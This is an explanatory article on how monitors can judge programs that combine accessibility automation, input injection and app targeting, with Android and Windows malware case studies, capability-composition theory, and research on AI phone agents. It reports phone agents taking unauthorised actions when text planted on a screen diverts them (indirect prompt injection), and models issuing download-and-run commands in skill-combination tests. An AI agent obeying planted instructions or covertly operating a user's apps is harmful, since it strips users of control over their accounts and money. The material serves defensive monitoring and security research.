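# Judging combinations of accessibility automation, input injection and process targeting

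## What are these three capabilities, and what can a monitor see of them?

Accessibility automation, input injection and process targeting are three ways for one program to interact with another on the same device. Accessibility automation means reading another program's screen as structured text and operating its buttons and fields. Input injection means sending taps, clicks or keystrokes from software as if the user had made them. Process targeting means selecting a particular running program or app to observe or act on. Screen readers use accessibility automation to read menus aloud to blind people, and people who cannot operate a touchscreen rely on input injection. Companies that test their own apps use all three capabilities, as do AI agents that carry out tasks on a phone and banking trojans, which are malicious apps that pose as harmless ones to get into victims' accounts.

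A monitor is a person or program that watches software or an AI agent and decides whether to allow, question or stop what it does. Legitimate and malicious programs have the same capabilities, so a monitor can tell little from their presence alone. Judging a program requires understanding how the capabilities work and which of their traces the monitor can see.

### Accessibility automation

Operating systems maintain an accessibility tree, a structured description of what is on the screen. Jorvik Software's *The Accessibility API Is Underrated* (2026), a developer's note about macOS, describes every window, button, text field and label as a node in this tree with a role, value, position, parent and children. A screen reader such as Apple's VoiceOver or Android's TalkBack moves through these nodes and reads them aloud.

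The programming libraries that let software read the tree usually also let it operate the elements it reads. *A11y Attacks* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2014) reviewed accessibility support in Windows, Ubuntu Linux, iOS and Android ("a11y" is short for "accessibility"). The libraries it describes notify a program when the display changes, and let the program query what an element contains and synthesise input to that element. A program that asks to read or to act will therefore often be able to do both.

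A screen reader needs broad access because describing one element usefully can require reading the elements around it. Android Developers' *Create your own accessibility service (Views)*, Google's guide for programmers, gives the example of a weekly calendar. If a user selects a slot and hears only "4 PM", without the weekday or the date, the announcement is useless for arranging a meeting.

### How an accessibility service works on Android

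On Android, an accessibility service does this work. The operating system lets it read other programs' interfaces and operate them for the user. The developer declares the service in the app's manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it needs. An accompanying configuration specifies which kinds of event the service should receive, whether it may retrieve the contents of windows, and, optionally, which apps it should receive events from. If the developer doesn't list any apps, the service receives events from all of them.

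According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityService*, the official technical reference, only the user can start a declared accessibility service, by turning it on in the device settings. The service then runs in the background until the user turns it off or it disables itself.

Each time the user presses a button or moves to a text field, Android sends the service an event. The service can then retrieve the tree for the active window, examine the element and its neighbours, choose an action and perform it. Services have been able to move the focus and press elements since 2011, and to scroll lists and work with text fields since 2012. They can also press Back, return to the home screen and open the notifications. According to the current reference, they can now make touchscreen gestures, take screenshots, place overlays on top of other apps, and observe key presses before the rest of the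 system receives them. But a screenshot fails if the window contains content that the app has marked as secure, and the tree may be out of date by the time the service reads it.

Google's documentation is slightly inconsistent about who these services are for. The reference restricts them to helping users with disabilities, while the guide also mentions people who are driving, looking after a small child or attending a loud party. Neither statement affects what an enabled service can technically do.

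The Windows counterpart is UI Automation. Microsoft's *UI Automation Clients Overview* lists screen readers, speech recognition programs and software testing tools among the API's clients. Much as on Android, clients can navigate a tree of elements, read properties, invoke functions and receive events that report changes. A newer Microsoft overview also covers both assistive technology and automated testing.

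On macOS, the user grants accessibility access to each app separately. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* explains that when an app tries to control the computer through accessibility features, an alert appears, and the user must then grant access in the Privacy & Security settings. Apple advises granting it only to apps the user knows and trusts. Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac* describes a separate Automation setting for apps that use another app's features without the user opening that app. Jorvik Software observes that the macOS interface gives a program access to the accessibility tree whatever its reason for reading it.

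### Input injection

Switch control shows why an operating system has to accept input generated by software. Google's *Control your Android device with Switch Access* describes the basic method, scanning, in which the tool highlights the items on the screen one after another until the user selects one with a switch. The switch may be an external button, a keyboard or the phone's volume key. Google's listing for the app adds that the camera can also serve as the switch, so that a smile or a raised eyebrow makes the selection. Switch Access then carries out the tap. A user can also record a gesture, such as two swipes that turn two pages of an e-book, and start it with a single switch, so one human signal may produce several injected ones.

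Attackers use the same mechanism. MITRE's *Input Injection* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, covers simulated clicks, system-wide actions such as Back, and text inserted into fields. MITRE defines the term as something a malicious application does, but notes that password managers legitimately insert text when they fill in a login form. A neutral definition is more useful for a monitor, because taps injected by malicious and legitimate applications differ only in their origin.

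That origin matters because, before a risky operation, the operating system asks for consent in a dialog and treats a click on the button as the user's answer. Jang and colleagues point out that software able to generate the click breaks the assumption that input always results from something the user did.

### Process targeting, and why it is not process injection

App testing is an everyday use of process targeting. Android Developers' *Write automated tests with UI Automator* describes a framework that lets a tester start one named app, wait for it to appear, find elements by their text or description, and click or type into them. The test might check that a login page still works after an update. The framework does all of this "from outside of the app's process", which lets a company test the same version of the app that its customers will receive.

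How a program selects a target depends on the operating system. On macOS, a developer can address any running application by its process ID, the number the system uses to identify it. Android is more restrictive. MITRE's *Process Discovery* (2017) states that since Android 7 an app cannot get the list of running processes without abusing elevated privileges. MITRE's *Software Discovery* (2017) adds that Android 11 began to filter what an app can find out about other installed apps. An accessibility service can still detect which app is in the foreground, and the trojan SharkBot used one to do this.

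On Android, a user who turns on a single accessibility service can give a program all three capabilities at once. Finding them together in one program is therefore much less of a coincidence than it would be if each needed its own permission.

Process targeting and process injection are different kinds of access, but they are easy to confuse, partly because the terms "input injection" and "process targeting" often appear together. MITRE's *Process Injection* (2017) defines process injection as executing arbitrary code in the address space, or working memory, of a separate live process. That code may gain access to the other program's memory and network resources, and possibly to higher privileges. A test tool that targets a banking app stays outside it. The tool reads what the app exposes on its screens and presses buttons that a user could press. It can still do serious harm, since a user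 can transfer money, but a monitor that reports it for process injection has made a factual error.

### Three programs with the same capabilities

A switch-control tool, an AI phone agent and a banking trojan together show the difficulty. Google's Switch Access can stand for the first.

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The agent reads the accessibility tree, and in some set-ups a screenshot, and passes this information to a language model. The model chooses whether to tap, scroll, type or open another app next. The agent then reads the screen again.

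The trojan, Crocodilus, was discovered in March 2025, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mobile ATT&CK Changelog*, which lists Turkey, Poland, Spain, Brazil and the United States among the countries where it had targets. MITRE's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017) describes how it asks the victim to enable an accessibility service, connects to its operators' server for instructions, monitors events continuously and captures items on the screen, such as the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. According to other MITRE entries, it also clicks, swipes and collects the list of installed apps.

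| Program | Reads | Operates | Sends off the device | Acts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-control tool | Items on the current screen, in order to highlight them | The item the user selects, in whichever app is open | Nothing that scanning and selecting require | The person pressing the switch |
| AI phone agent | The accessibility tree, sometimes with screenshots | The apps that its task calls for | Screen contents, if its language model runs elsewhere | The user who set the task, unless text planted on a screen diverts it |
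| Banking trojan | Events and on-screen text, including wallet keys | Other apps and the phone's own navigation, by taps and swipes | Traffic with its operators' server | The attacker |

The programs are nearly the same in the first three columns and differ mainly in the last. That column describes a relationship between software and a person, which no operating system records directly.

Agents of this kind are also becoming ordinary products. In December 2025 the Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE, went on sale to developers with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which can move between apps to make bookings and answer messages. Lawfare describes an agent that can access the screen and all app content and can tap as if it were the user. *Gemini Wants To Take Over Your Android Phone* (Kashif, 2026) reported Google's plan for its own assistant to carry out tasks across apps.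 In late November 2026, *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported evidence that OpenAI is testing calls, text messages and screen viewing in its Android app. A program's use of an AI model doesn't show that the program is honest, since the trojan described in *New Android malware uses AI to take over your phone* (The News International, 2026) gives a live AI assistant control of the accessibility tree.

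### EDR and ATT&CK

Much of the practical experience with such judgments comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that records events on laptops, phones and other devices, matches them against known attack behaviour and raises alerts. Anton Chuvakin of the research firm Gartner coined the term in 2013, originally as "endpoint threat detection and response". A typical product collects data from many devices in one place, where analysts can search it and investigate alerts. EDR mainly alerts analysts, but some vendors combine it with functions that block programs, so a false detection could stop a user's screen reader from working.

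MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that some EDR vendors build on. It breaks attacks down into techniques, each with a number, a name and a description. The full entries also include affected platforms, examples of malware, possible countermeasures and advice on detection. Input injection is technique T1516 and abuse of accessibility features is T1453. Process targeting has no single equivalent among the entries discussed here; process discovery and software discovery come closest. The entries describe behaviour that attackers have used, but do not include how often honest programs behave in the same way. An analyst can therefore tell from a match what kind of action took place, but not whether it was an attack.

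### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can examine a program's declared permissions, events on the device and network traffic. If the program is an AI agent, the monitor may also be able to read the agent's log.

A monitor can read a program's declared permissions before the program has done anything. They reveal part of its capability set, which is everything it is able to do, whether or not it does it. For an accessibility service, they reveal a lot. The notice for Switch Access states that the app can "observe your actions, retrieve window content, and observe text that you type", and a trojan with the same grant could truthfully display the same notice. On Android, a service must declare in its configuration file that it can retrieve window content, but it can change the list of apps it attends to while it is running, so an inspection at installation may not show its current targets.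 Some programs do not use an accessibility service at all. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* reports that the Doubao phone gives its assistant a system-level permission to inject input, which manufacturers normally reserve for their own components. A monitor that checked only the list of enabled accessibility services would miss it. Permissions are also still changing. Vargas (2026), in *Android's most powerful app permission*, reported that Android 17 may let trusted apps control screen content while the phone is locked, with a clearer warning to the user.

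Events on the device show what a program does with its permissions. The best evidence is a trace of the program's calls to the operating system, which can show an accessibility service pressing a button in another app. In MITRE's *Detection of Input Injection* (2025), such traces come from app vetting, in which an analyst runs the app under instrumentation. The software companies use to manage their staff's phones supplies much less, mainly an inventory of apps and their status. MITRE tells analysts to treat these records as periodic observations and not to infer unobserved calls or activity from them.

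MITRE also suggests using context to raise or lower suspicion. An organisation can keep a list of approved assistive tools and a list of sensitive apps, such as those for banking and payments. Injected input into a sensitive app raises confidence from medium to high. A monitor can also check how long ago the user last touched the screen. By default, if more than five seconds have passed, an action without an expected change of app counts as injected. This rule is sensible for detecting a trojan on an idle phone, but not for someone who operates the phone by raising an eyebrow, unless the monitor counts a switch selection as a touch. The MITRE entry on accessibility abuse has a similar problem. Its advice is to use events from many different apps, including sensitive ones, to distinguish malware from single-purpose assistive software, but a general screen reader has to work in every app its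 user opens, including banking apps.

Network traffic shows whether a program communicates with the outside and with whom. A company may see the names of the servers a phone looks up, the connections it makes and how much data passes, but it can read the content only where it has installed equipment that decrypts the traffic. Crocodilus contacts a server and receives instructions. An AI agent with a remote language model looks similar from outside, since it sends a description of the screen and gets back the next action. A two-way exchange is therefore weak evidence of malware, and the identity of the server is more informative. An unfamiliar address needs an explanation, but it may simply belong to a small company that hosts its own model.

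An AI agent's log can contain the instruction the agent acted on, which the other records lack. Deivasigamani and colleagues used such logs to study indirect prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a page, message or app for an instruction. They ran 420 trials on physical Android phones and labelled each by hand, using the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls (the taps and other operations it requested), its movements between apps and its final response. They needed this combination because some attacks succeeded only in part. In the most resistant pairing of framework and model, the attack fully succeeded in 15 per cent of trials, but the agent took at least one unauthorised action in 27.5 per cent, so an observer who looked only for completed attacks would have missed nearly half of those cases. Each configuration had only five trials, so the percentages describe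 this experiment and are not estimates for agents in general.

In an agent's log, tool calls are more trustworthy evidence than written reasoning. A tool call records an operation that the agent requested, and a monitor can compare it with events on the device. The reasoning is text that the model produced, and Deivasigamani and colleagues caution that it can be incomplete or fail to reflect how the model made its decision. For example, if an agent asked to summarise a shopping list opens the phone's settings, the monitor has good evidence that it departed from the task, but if its reasoning only mentions the settings, the agent may be reporting what the list said.

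## How has malware used accessibility features?

Most of the public record concerns Android phones. By 2017 attackers had used accessibility services to click through the installation of adware, but the victim could watch this on the screen. That year *Cloak and Dagger*, by Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, demonstrated an attack hidden from the victim.

### The research warnings

The attack combines an accessibility service with Android's separate permission to draw over other apps. An app with only the overlay permission can show a false screen, but it cannot follow what the user does in response. An app with only an accessibility service can press buttons in other apps, but the user soon notices the results on the screen. An app with both can operate the phone behind an image of what the user expects to see. It must read the screen, recognise the target app or prompt, and supply the input,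 so it uses all three capabilities.

Fratantonio and colleagues tested whether users would notice an attack by asking 20 people to try an app the researchers had built and then log in to Facebook with a test account. During the session, the app tricked each participant into turning on its accessibility service, installed a second app with every permission enabled, and stole the test password. None of the 20 suspected an attack. Even after the researchers told them that the app was malicious and had compromised the phone, nobody could point to anything unusual.

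None of the 20 people noticed the attack, but the sample is small. Even if they were typical of phone users, the result is statistically compatible with about one user in seven noticing. Most victims would still be unaware, so a monitor cannot rely on the user to report this kind of attack.

Google acknowledged the problems when the researchers reported them but had no comprehensive fix by the time they published. Patches could fix a few of the attacks, but most followed from design decisions, such as automatically granting the overlay permission to any app from the Play Store, Google's official app store. Facebook, Uber and other widely used apps requested that permission, and the researchers understood that Google did not want to interrupt their users with another prompt. The store also accepted a test app that asked for both permissions. This is not very surprising, since some popular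 password managers and app lockers also asked for both.

Two years later, Naseri, Borges and colleagues examined in *AccessiLeaks* (2019) how much an app could learn from an accessibility service without any overlay. Android was supposed to withhold the contents of password fields from these services. The researchers adapted an open-source app to register as an accessibility service with the lowest level of access. They typed passwords by hand into the login pages of 50 leading finance apps and 50 leading social media apps. All the finance apps let customers manage an account and transfer money. The service captured the password in 36 of the finance apps (72 per cent) and 40 of the social media apps (80 per cent).

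These percentages measure exposure at the time of the test, not theft, since the researchers typed the passwords themselves and stored them only in scrambled form. The test service also did much less than the attacks in *Cloak and Dagger*. It read what the user typed and recorded which app the text came from, but it never pressed a button, so a monitor that flagged only injected input would have missed it.

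Developers could stop the leak by changing one setting on the password field. The researchers' repair tool made the change automatically in the 40 open-source apps they tested, and 70 per cent of the developers they surveyed adopted it. But the setting withholds the text from screen readers as well as trojans, because it applies to every accessibility service.

Other safeguards did not work very well. Google's policy at the time was to e-mail developers whose apps used accessibility services and ask for a justification. Yet Naseri and colleagues kept their own keylogger (a program that records typing) in the Play Store for four months in 2018 without any notice from Google. They also built a tool that warned people when an app could be monitoring their input. Half of the participants in their user study would have followed the warning and withheld sensitive information.

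### The malware in MITRE's catalogue

Nobody lost money in either experiment. The most convenient list of malware that attackers have actually used is MITRE's entry for technique T1453, abuse of accessibility features. The May 2026 version lists eight families, which are groups of related versions of the same malware. The table sorts the uses of accessibility in that entry by purpose. A dash means only that the entry doesn't mention accessibility being used for that purpose, since the malware may do the same thing by other means.

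| Family | Steals | Changes permissions or settings | Resists removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anubis | – | – | Disables the removal of apps |
| Chameleon | – | Grants itself permissions; replaces biometric login with a PIN | Prevents uninstallation; disables Play Protect |
| CherryBlos | Cryptocurrency wallet credentials | – | – |
| Crocodilus | Wallet keys shown on the screen | – | – |
| DocSwap | Typed text | – | – |
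| FluBot | App credentials | – | Evades detection and removal |
| GodFather | Credentials and one-time passwords | – | Prevents uninstallation |
| VajraSpy | Private messages | Grants itself permissions | – |

Six of the eight malware programs use accessibility to steal secrets, and several of the descriptions name the targeted app. CherryBlos watches for a wallet app to open. GodFather collects one-time passwords from Google Authenticator, which many people use as a second check when they log in. VajraSpy intercepts WhatsApp and Signal conversations, so its victims lose privacy but not necessarily money.

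Chameleon and VajraSpy approve further permissions on the user's behalf. This makes the list of granted permissions less useful to a monitor, because those approved by malware look the same as those approved by the user. Chameleon also switches off Play Protect, Google's malware scanner for Android. It changes biometric login to a PIN, probably because a keylogger can record a PIN but not a fingerprint.

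Malware also operates the phone for other purposes. Anubis taps the screen without the victim's knowledge, and FluBot sends text messages to spread to other phones. The entry for DocSwap lists only keylogging.

Two versions of the Android spyware ClayRat show roughly what an accessibility service adds to malware. *Return of ClayRat*, an analysis by Zimperium, which sells mobile security software, describes an earlier version that could steal text messages, call logs and photos, place calls, and send messages to everyone in the victim's contact list. A later version added an accessibility service. It could then also record the victim's PIN, password or unlock pattern, use it to unlock and operate the phone when the owner wasn't using it, and place overlays on top of what the victim was looking at.

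### Coyote on Windows

Researchers first confirmed malicious use of Microsoft's UI Automation, the Windows counterpart of these services, in 2025. In December 2024, the internet security company Akamai had warned that attackers could use it to steal credentials, and demonstrated how. In July 2025, *Coyote in the Wild* (Peled, 2025) reported that a version of the banking trojan Coyote was doing something similar about two months after Akamai's warning.

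The Coyote trojan had been active in Latin America since at least February 2024, and the new version targeted users in Brazil. It carries a list of 75 web addresses of banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. It first checks the title of the victim's active window. If the title doesn't match anything on the list, it uses UI Automation to read the browser's tabs and address bar. It can check for matches even when the computer is offline. Its operators learn which financial services the victim uses, along with the names of the computer and the user.

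Peled's summary says that Coyote uses UI Automation to extract credentials, but his detailed analysis shows a narrower use. According to SecurityWeek's *Coyote Banking Trojan First to Abuse Microsoft UIA*, Coyote used the framework to identify the victim's bank and collected credentials through keylogging and fake login screens. UI Automation therefore gave this trojan two of the three capabilities, reading and selecting a target. Akamai also demonstrated changing the address in a browser and simulating a click, but Peled did not report Coyote doing either.

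UI Automation made Coyote easier to write. Without the framework, Peled explains, a programmer who wants to read the contents of another application's window needs to know in detail how that application is built. UI Automation presents every application in the same form so that a screen reader can work with programs the screen reader's developers have never seen, and a trojan benefits in the same way.

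### The cases of 2026

Zimperium's *Mobile Banking Heist* (2026) counted 34 active families of mobile banking malware during the previous year. In April 2026 the company described four active campaigns that abused accessibility features. RecruitRat, SaferRat, Astrinox and Massiv together targeted more than 800 banking, cryptocurrency and social media apps, according to Financial IT's *Zimperium zLabs Uncovers Four Active Android Banking Trojan Campaigns* (2026). That figure does not show how many accounts the attackers emptied.

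#### RatHat

*New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026) summarises an analysis that Zimperium published in September of RatHat, the AI-assisted trojan mentioned earlier. Victims install RatHat from fake download pages, sometimes believing it is a streaming app or a browser. The app then displays a false story about a network restriction or a promise of money to pressure them into turning on its accessibility service.

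RatHat then uses an AI model to read the screen and decide where to tap or scroll, whereas an ordinary trojan follows a fixed script. It also shows fake login screens for selected apps, most of them financial. It therefore combines reading the screen, operating the phone and selecting targets. Victims can lose bank logins, one-time codes and the PIN or pattern that unlocks the phone. The trojan can restore itself after the victim uninstalls it.

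The model changes how the attack proceeds more than what it achieves. Arntz notes that security tools that rely on signatures or fixed rules have more trouble recognising the trojan because its taps may differ from one phone to the next. The taps still leave traces. Zimperium's *Threat Intelligence* reports that the company exposed RatHat with the help of Android's intrusion logs, which record events at the operating-system level.

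RatHat was not the first Android malware to use an AI model while running. *First Android malware discovered to use Google Gemini*, a notice from Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team, describes PromptSpy, which used Gemini. PromptSpy could capture the lock-screen PIN, record the screen and give its operators remote control, and it used accessibility services and invisible overlays to block ordinary attempts to uninstall it. Zimperium also tracks ArcticRAT, which uses xAI's Grok model to search stolen text messages for one-time passwords and account balances. Grok has no reported role in operating the phone.

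#### TZRat

ESET's *Silent takeover* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a trojan that the security company discovered in September and named TZRat. ESET then found it on devices in Romania and the United Arab Emirates. The trojan poses as Google's Chrome browser. It was never in the Play Store, and ESET has not established how it reached its victims.

TZRat asks the user to turn on its accessibility service, which lets it read the screen and tap. It then shows a fake Chrome loading screen and changes the phone's settings behind it. Later it can display a fake update, a low-battery warning or a black screen while it works in other apps. Fratantonio and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of concealment on 20 volunteers nine years earlier.

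Android's settings menus differ between phones, so TZRat finds the right buttons using a list of menu phrases in 38 languages. RatHat uses an AI model for the same problem. A monitor that looks for an AI connection would treat the two trojans very differently, although both produce taps that the user did not make and both seek the same kind of information.

ESET concludes that TZRat is meant to steal financial information, and attributes it with medium confidence to a Chinese-speaking group because its code and control panel contain Chinese text. The trojan records typing and streams the victim's screen to its operators without any visible sign. *Suspected Chinese-speaking hackers spy on Android phones in Romania, UAE* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that it can take photos, record sound, track the victim's location and collect app passwords. ESET did not report how many devices the malware had infected.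 Play Protect now guards against the known versions.

#### Thefts from bank accounts in Taiwan

On 26 November 2026, Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau announced that it had received more than 100 reports of unauthorised transfers from online bank accounts since September. By 21 November the losses exceeded NT$17.42 million (roughly US$500,000), though this figure needs careful reading. The victims were customers of 18 banks, one securities firm and three electronic payment companies, according to 周 (2026), in *黃果、紅果假追劇App藏木馬！睡夢中也能盜存款 刑事局拆解手法*.

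These figures cover online banking thefts in general. *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026), an English-language account of the announcement, says the bureau examined some victims' phones and found installation files for a fake short-drama video app, which installed a trojan. In other cases somebody had logged in to the account from an unknown device, which does not require control of the victim's phone. The published total includes both kinds of case, so the trojan took at most that amount from the people who reported thefts, and possibly much less.

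Some press coverage lost this distinction. In *裝「假黃果短劇App」中招！上百人網銀遭盜轉千萬* (張, 2026), the news site Newtalk reported the facts under a headline that links the fake app to about a hundred victims and losses of more than ten million Taiwanese dollars. A more careful report from Taiwan's public broadcaster, *警追查網銀盜轉案受害者共通點 部分手機皆下載追劇App* (張, 2026), states that some of the victims had installed the fake app or clicked on unknown video links.

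The trojan combined all three capabilities. The victim turned on the accessibility service after repeated on-screen instructions. The trojan then covered the screen and, within tens of seconds, obtained 12 kinds of permission, including access to text messages, the camera and the microphone. Its operators could record passwords, read and delete text messages, prevent the victim from removing the program, and use the mobile banking app on the victim's own phone. A bank's usual checks give little protection here because the thief has the customer's password and receives their one-time codes.

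Some people who reported thefts said the transfers took place between late evening and early morning, and that no one-time codes had arrived by text. The trojan can delete messages, which would explain the missing codes, but the police have not made that connection. An intruder who logged in from another device might have avoided the text messages in some other way.

### What recurs

In most of these cases the malware reads the screen, operates the phone and selects a valuable target. DocSwap and Coyote are exceptions. DocSwap's entry in the MITRE catalogue lists only the recording of typed text, and Coyote used UI Automation to read the screen and select a target but took credentials by other means. A monitor that alerted only when it found all three capabilities in the accessibility framework would have missed both.

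The *Cloak and Dagger* app, the later ClayRat, PromptSpy, RatHat, TZRat and the Taiwanese trojan also used screen overlays, either to hide what they were doing or to collect a password. Permission to draw over other apps often accompanies the three capabilities in the recorded cases, though it is not one of them, and it helps explain why victims notice so little.

The attackers usually rely on deception and Android's intended features rather than software flaws. The victims of RatHat, TZRat and the Taiwanese trojan were tricked into installing an app and turning on its accessibility service, which gave the app the access that such services are designed to have. RatHat and TZRat then gained higher privileges through debugging features that Android provides for developers. *Cloak and Dagger* is a partial exception, because its test app got the user's consent by bypassing a protection that Google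 had added to the consent screen. ESET also found a possible overlap between TZRat's servers and those of DarkSword, a set of exploits for iPhones, so TZRat may be linked to attackers who do use software flaws.

Security updates and exploit monitors are less useful against malware that gains access when the user turns on an accessibility service. Fixing software flaws does not stop an attack that does not need them, and a monitor that searches for exploits may find none. The phone will record that the user turned the service on, but not what the user believed the app was for.

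## Why can a set of harmless capabilities be harmful?

In the *Cloak and Dagger* experiments, the overlay permission and the accessibility service were together enough to operate a phone without the user noticing, though neither was enough on its own. Simple logic explains how this can happen and shows that a monitor learns little about a program from a list of its capabilities.

### Rules and closure

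In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) treats a capability as anything a system can do, such as searching a database or generating text. A rule has some capabilities as preconditions and others as results. It fires only when all its preconditions are present, so having two out of three has no effect. The closure of a capability set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until they add nothing new.

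To compute a closure, a program can give each rule a counter that starts at the number of its preconditions. Whenever the system gains a capability, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it. When a rule's counter reaches zero, the program adds the rule's results to the system's set of capabilities. This is fast even for large systems because the work grows in proportion to the size of the rule list.

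The closure can be much larger than the starting set. Spera's example is an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding the request lets it search for flights and hotels and check visa requirements. The profile and the two searches together let it find the best price. After five rounds, the assistant has all twelve capabilities in the example, including selling a discounted package.

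A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The smallest case in which safety fails has two harmless capabilities (u1 and u2), one forbidden capability (f), and a single rule that u1 and u2 together give f.

- cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe.
- cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe.
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

This is the complete proof of Spera's central theorem, that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. The proof requires a rule with more than one precondition. If every rule had only one, any harmful capability reachable from the combined set could be traced back, step by step, to a single capability in one of the original sets, so that set would already have been unsafe.

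### Three capabilities and the list of minimal unsafe sets

The three capabilities that a phone monitor checks can serve as preconditions in the same way. Suppose the forbidden result is moving money out of a chosen banking app without the user's decision, and that this requires reading the screen, injecting input and targeting the app. A program that can only read and target can find the banking app and read the balance, but can't press anything. One that can only target and inject can open the app and tap, but can't see the buttons. One that can only read and inject can operate whatever app is on the screen, but can't pick out the banking app. A monitor that checked the capabilities one at a time or in pairs would find nothing wrong.

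The remedy is to check the whole set of capabilities together. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but a monitor doesn't have to check each one, because it can compute the closure of the set that the program has. The same applies to skills, the installable packages that give an AI agent further abilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured risky combinations in pairs of skills and left larger groups to later work. If three skills each supplied one of three preconditions for harm, every pair would pass a pairwise check. The paper's proposed installation check avoids this problem because it combines the capabilities of everything the user has installed.

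Spera also describes the boundary between safe and unsafe sets. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so the boundary consists of minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if they lose any one member. A capability set is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of these. A monitor could list the minimal unsafe sets in advance and check each new program against the list, although the list can be long. If a forbidden result needs ten intermediate steps, and either of two capabilities can supply each step, there are more than a thousand minimal unsafe sets.

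Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* allows an AI agent no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The rule is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection until developers can reliably detect and refuse it. Any two properties are acceptable, so the three together form a minimal unsafe set. A phone agent that reads incoming messages, opens the user's banking app and taps buttons has all three.

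Which sets of capabilities count as unsafe depends on what the monitor's designers forbid. Naseri and colleagues captured passwords with an accessibility service that never pressed a button. If the designers forbid learning a typed password, the ability to read the screen may be enough to break the rule. In that case, the minimal unsafe set has one member, the set of three becomes redundant, and the monitor flags every program that can read the screen, including every screen reader.

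### How common and how new this is

Rules with several preconditions are common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks for AI systems, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 383 of them (42.6 per cent), at least one step depended on several others together. The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench.

These are normal task dependencies, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The percentage suggests that a monitor whose rules each have a single precondition would misdescribe many real tasks, but it doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous. The ToolBench figure depends on an automatic labelling rule, which Spera checked by having two people label a tenth of the sample. Results from two other benchmarks were still pending.

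Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) restates the theory in Datalog, a language of if–then rules for querying databases. The theorem then takes one line. Given the rule "if p1 and p2, then q", a database containing only p1 doesn't yield q, and neither does one containing only p2, but a database containing both does. Spera proves that capability systems of this kind and the simplest form of Datalog can be translated into each other exactly, and concludes that the effect will appear in any system with such joint rules. (This second paper attributes the 42.6 per cent to a telecommunications deployment. The account in the first paper, which names its benchmarks, is the better one to rely on.)

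The fact is therefore very general but elementary. Spera presents his theorem as the first formal proof for combinations of AI capabilities. He acknowledges that the underlying observation has long been known in logic and that security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades.

More practically, the Datalog version can explain an alert with a minimal unsafe set. In one of Spera's examples, a billing agent has five capabilities and a payment agent has three. Each agent is safe alone, but together they reach a result that the payment card industry's security standard forbids. The minimal unsafe set contains two capabilities, one from each agent, so an analyst knows that removing either would break that combination.

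### Secure components that leak when connected

Computer security researchers encountered a related problem in the 1980s while designing systems to handle both secret and public information. They hoped to verify each component separately and then connect them. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), McCullough showed that for several standard definitions of security, a system can fail to meet the definition even when each of its components meets it.

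*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote for the US Air Force, gives an example with two machines. A machine counts as secure if a person who sees only its public messages can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs. The first machine sends and receives secret messages, sends a public "stop" signal, and then announces whether the total number of secret messages was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because the machine may also have sent a secret message of its own, which would change the answer. The second machine works the same way, but it receives the "stop" signal instead of sending it.

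Suppose the machines are connected so that each receives the secret messages the other sends. Both then count the same messages, so their answers must match unless a secret message has arrived from outside. If one machine outputs "odd" and the other "even", a member of the public learns that somebody has sent secret input.

This failure differs from the one in Spera's model in that neither machine gains a new capability or does anything it was forbidden to do. The leak comes from comparing two outputs that were harmless separately. A monitor with a list of forbidden combinations would miss it unless somebody had foreseen that comparison.

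McCullough also found a remedy, a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change how a machine responds to public inputs, even one that follows immediately. If all the components have this property, the connected system has it too. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) lists other properties that are preserved however the components are connected, and shows that a combined system can have some security properties that no one has proved for its parts. Limiting the connections can also help. Noninterference is not preserved in general, but Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that it is when there is no feedback between components.

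These results qualify Spera's claim that checks on individual components can never be enough. They are not enough if they test only whether each component can reach something forbidden by itself, but stricter checks can work. In the capability model, if a platform withheld at least one member of every minimal unsafe set from all programs, no combination of programs would be unsafe. In the banking example, the platform could deny input injection to every program, but people who operate their phones with a switch would then be unable to use them.

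### What is possible and what a program does

A closure depends only on the capability set and the rules, so two programs with the same set must get the same verdict, however they use it. If the model contains only the three capabilities that Switch Access and Crocodilus share, any rule that flags the trojan also flags the assistive tool. Adding finer capabilities, such as contact with a remote server, helps only if the programs differ in them.

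Experiments show that AI agents with the same capabilities can behave differently. Wang and colleagues explicitly asked three Claude models to download a program and run it. Each model had nine trials, with the same three pairs of skills. Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both steps in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The researchers recorded the commands but did not establish whether a download would have succeeded.

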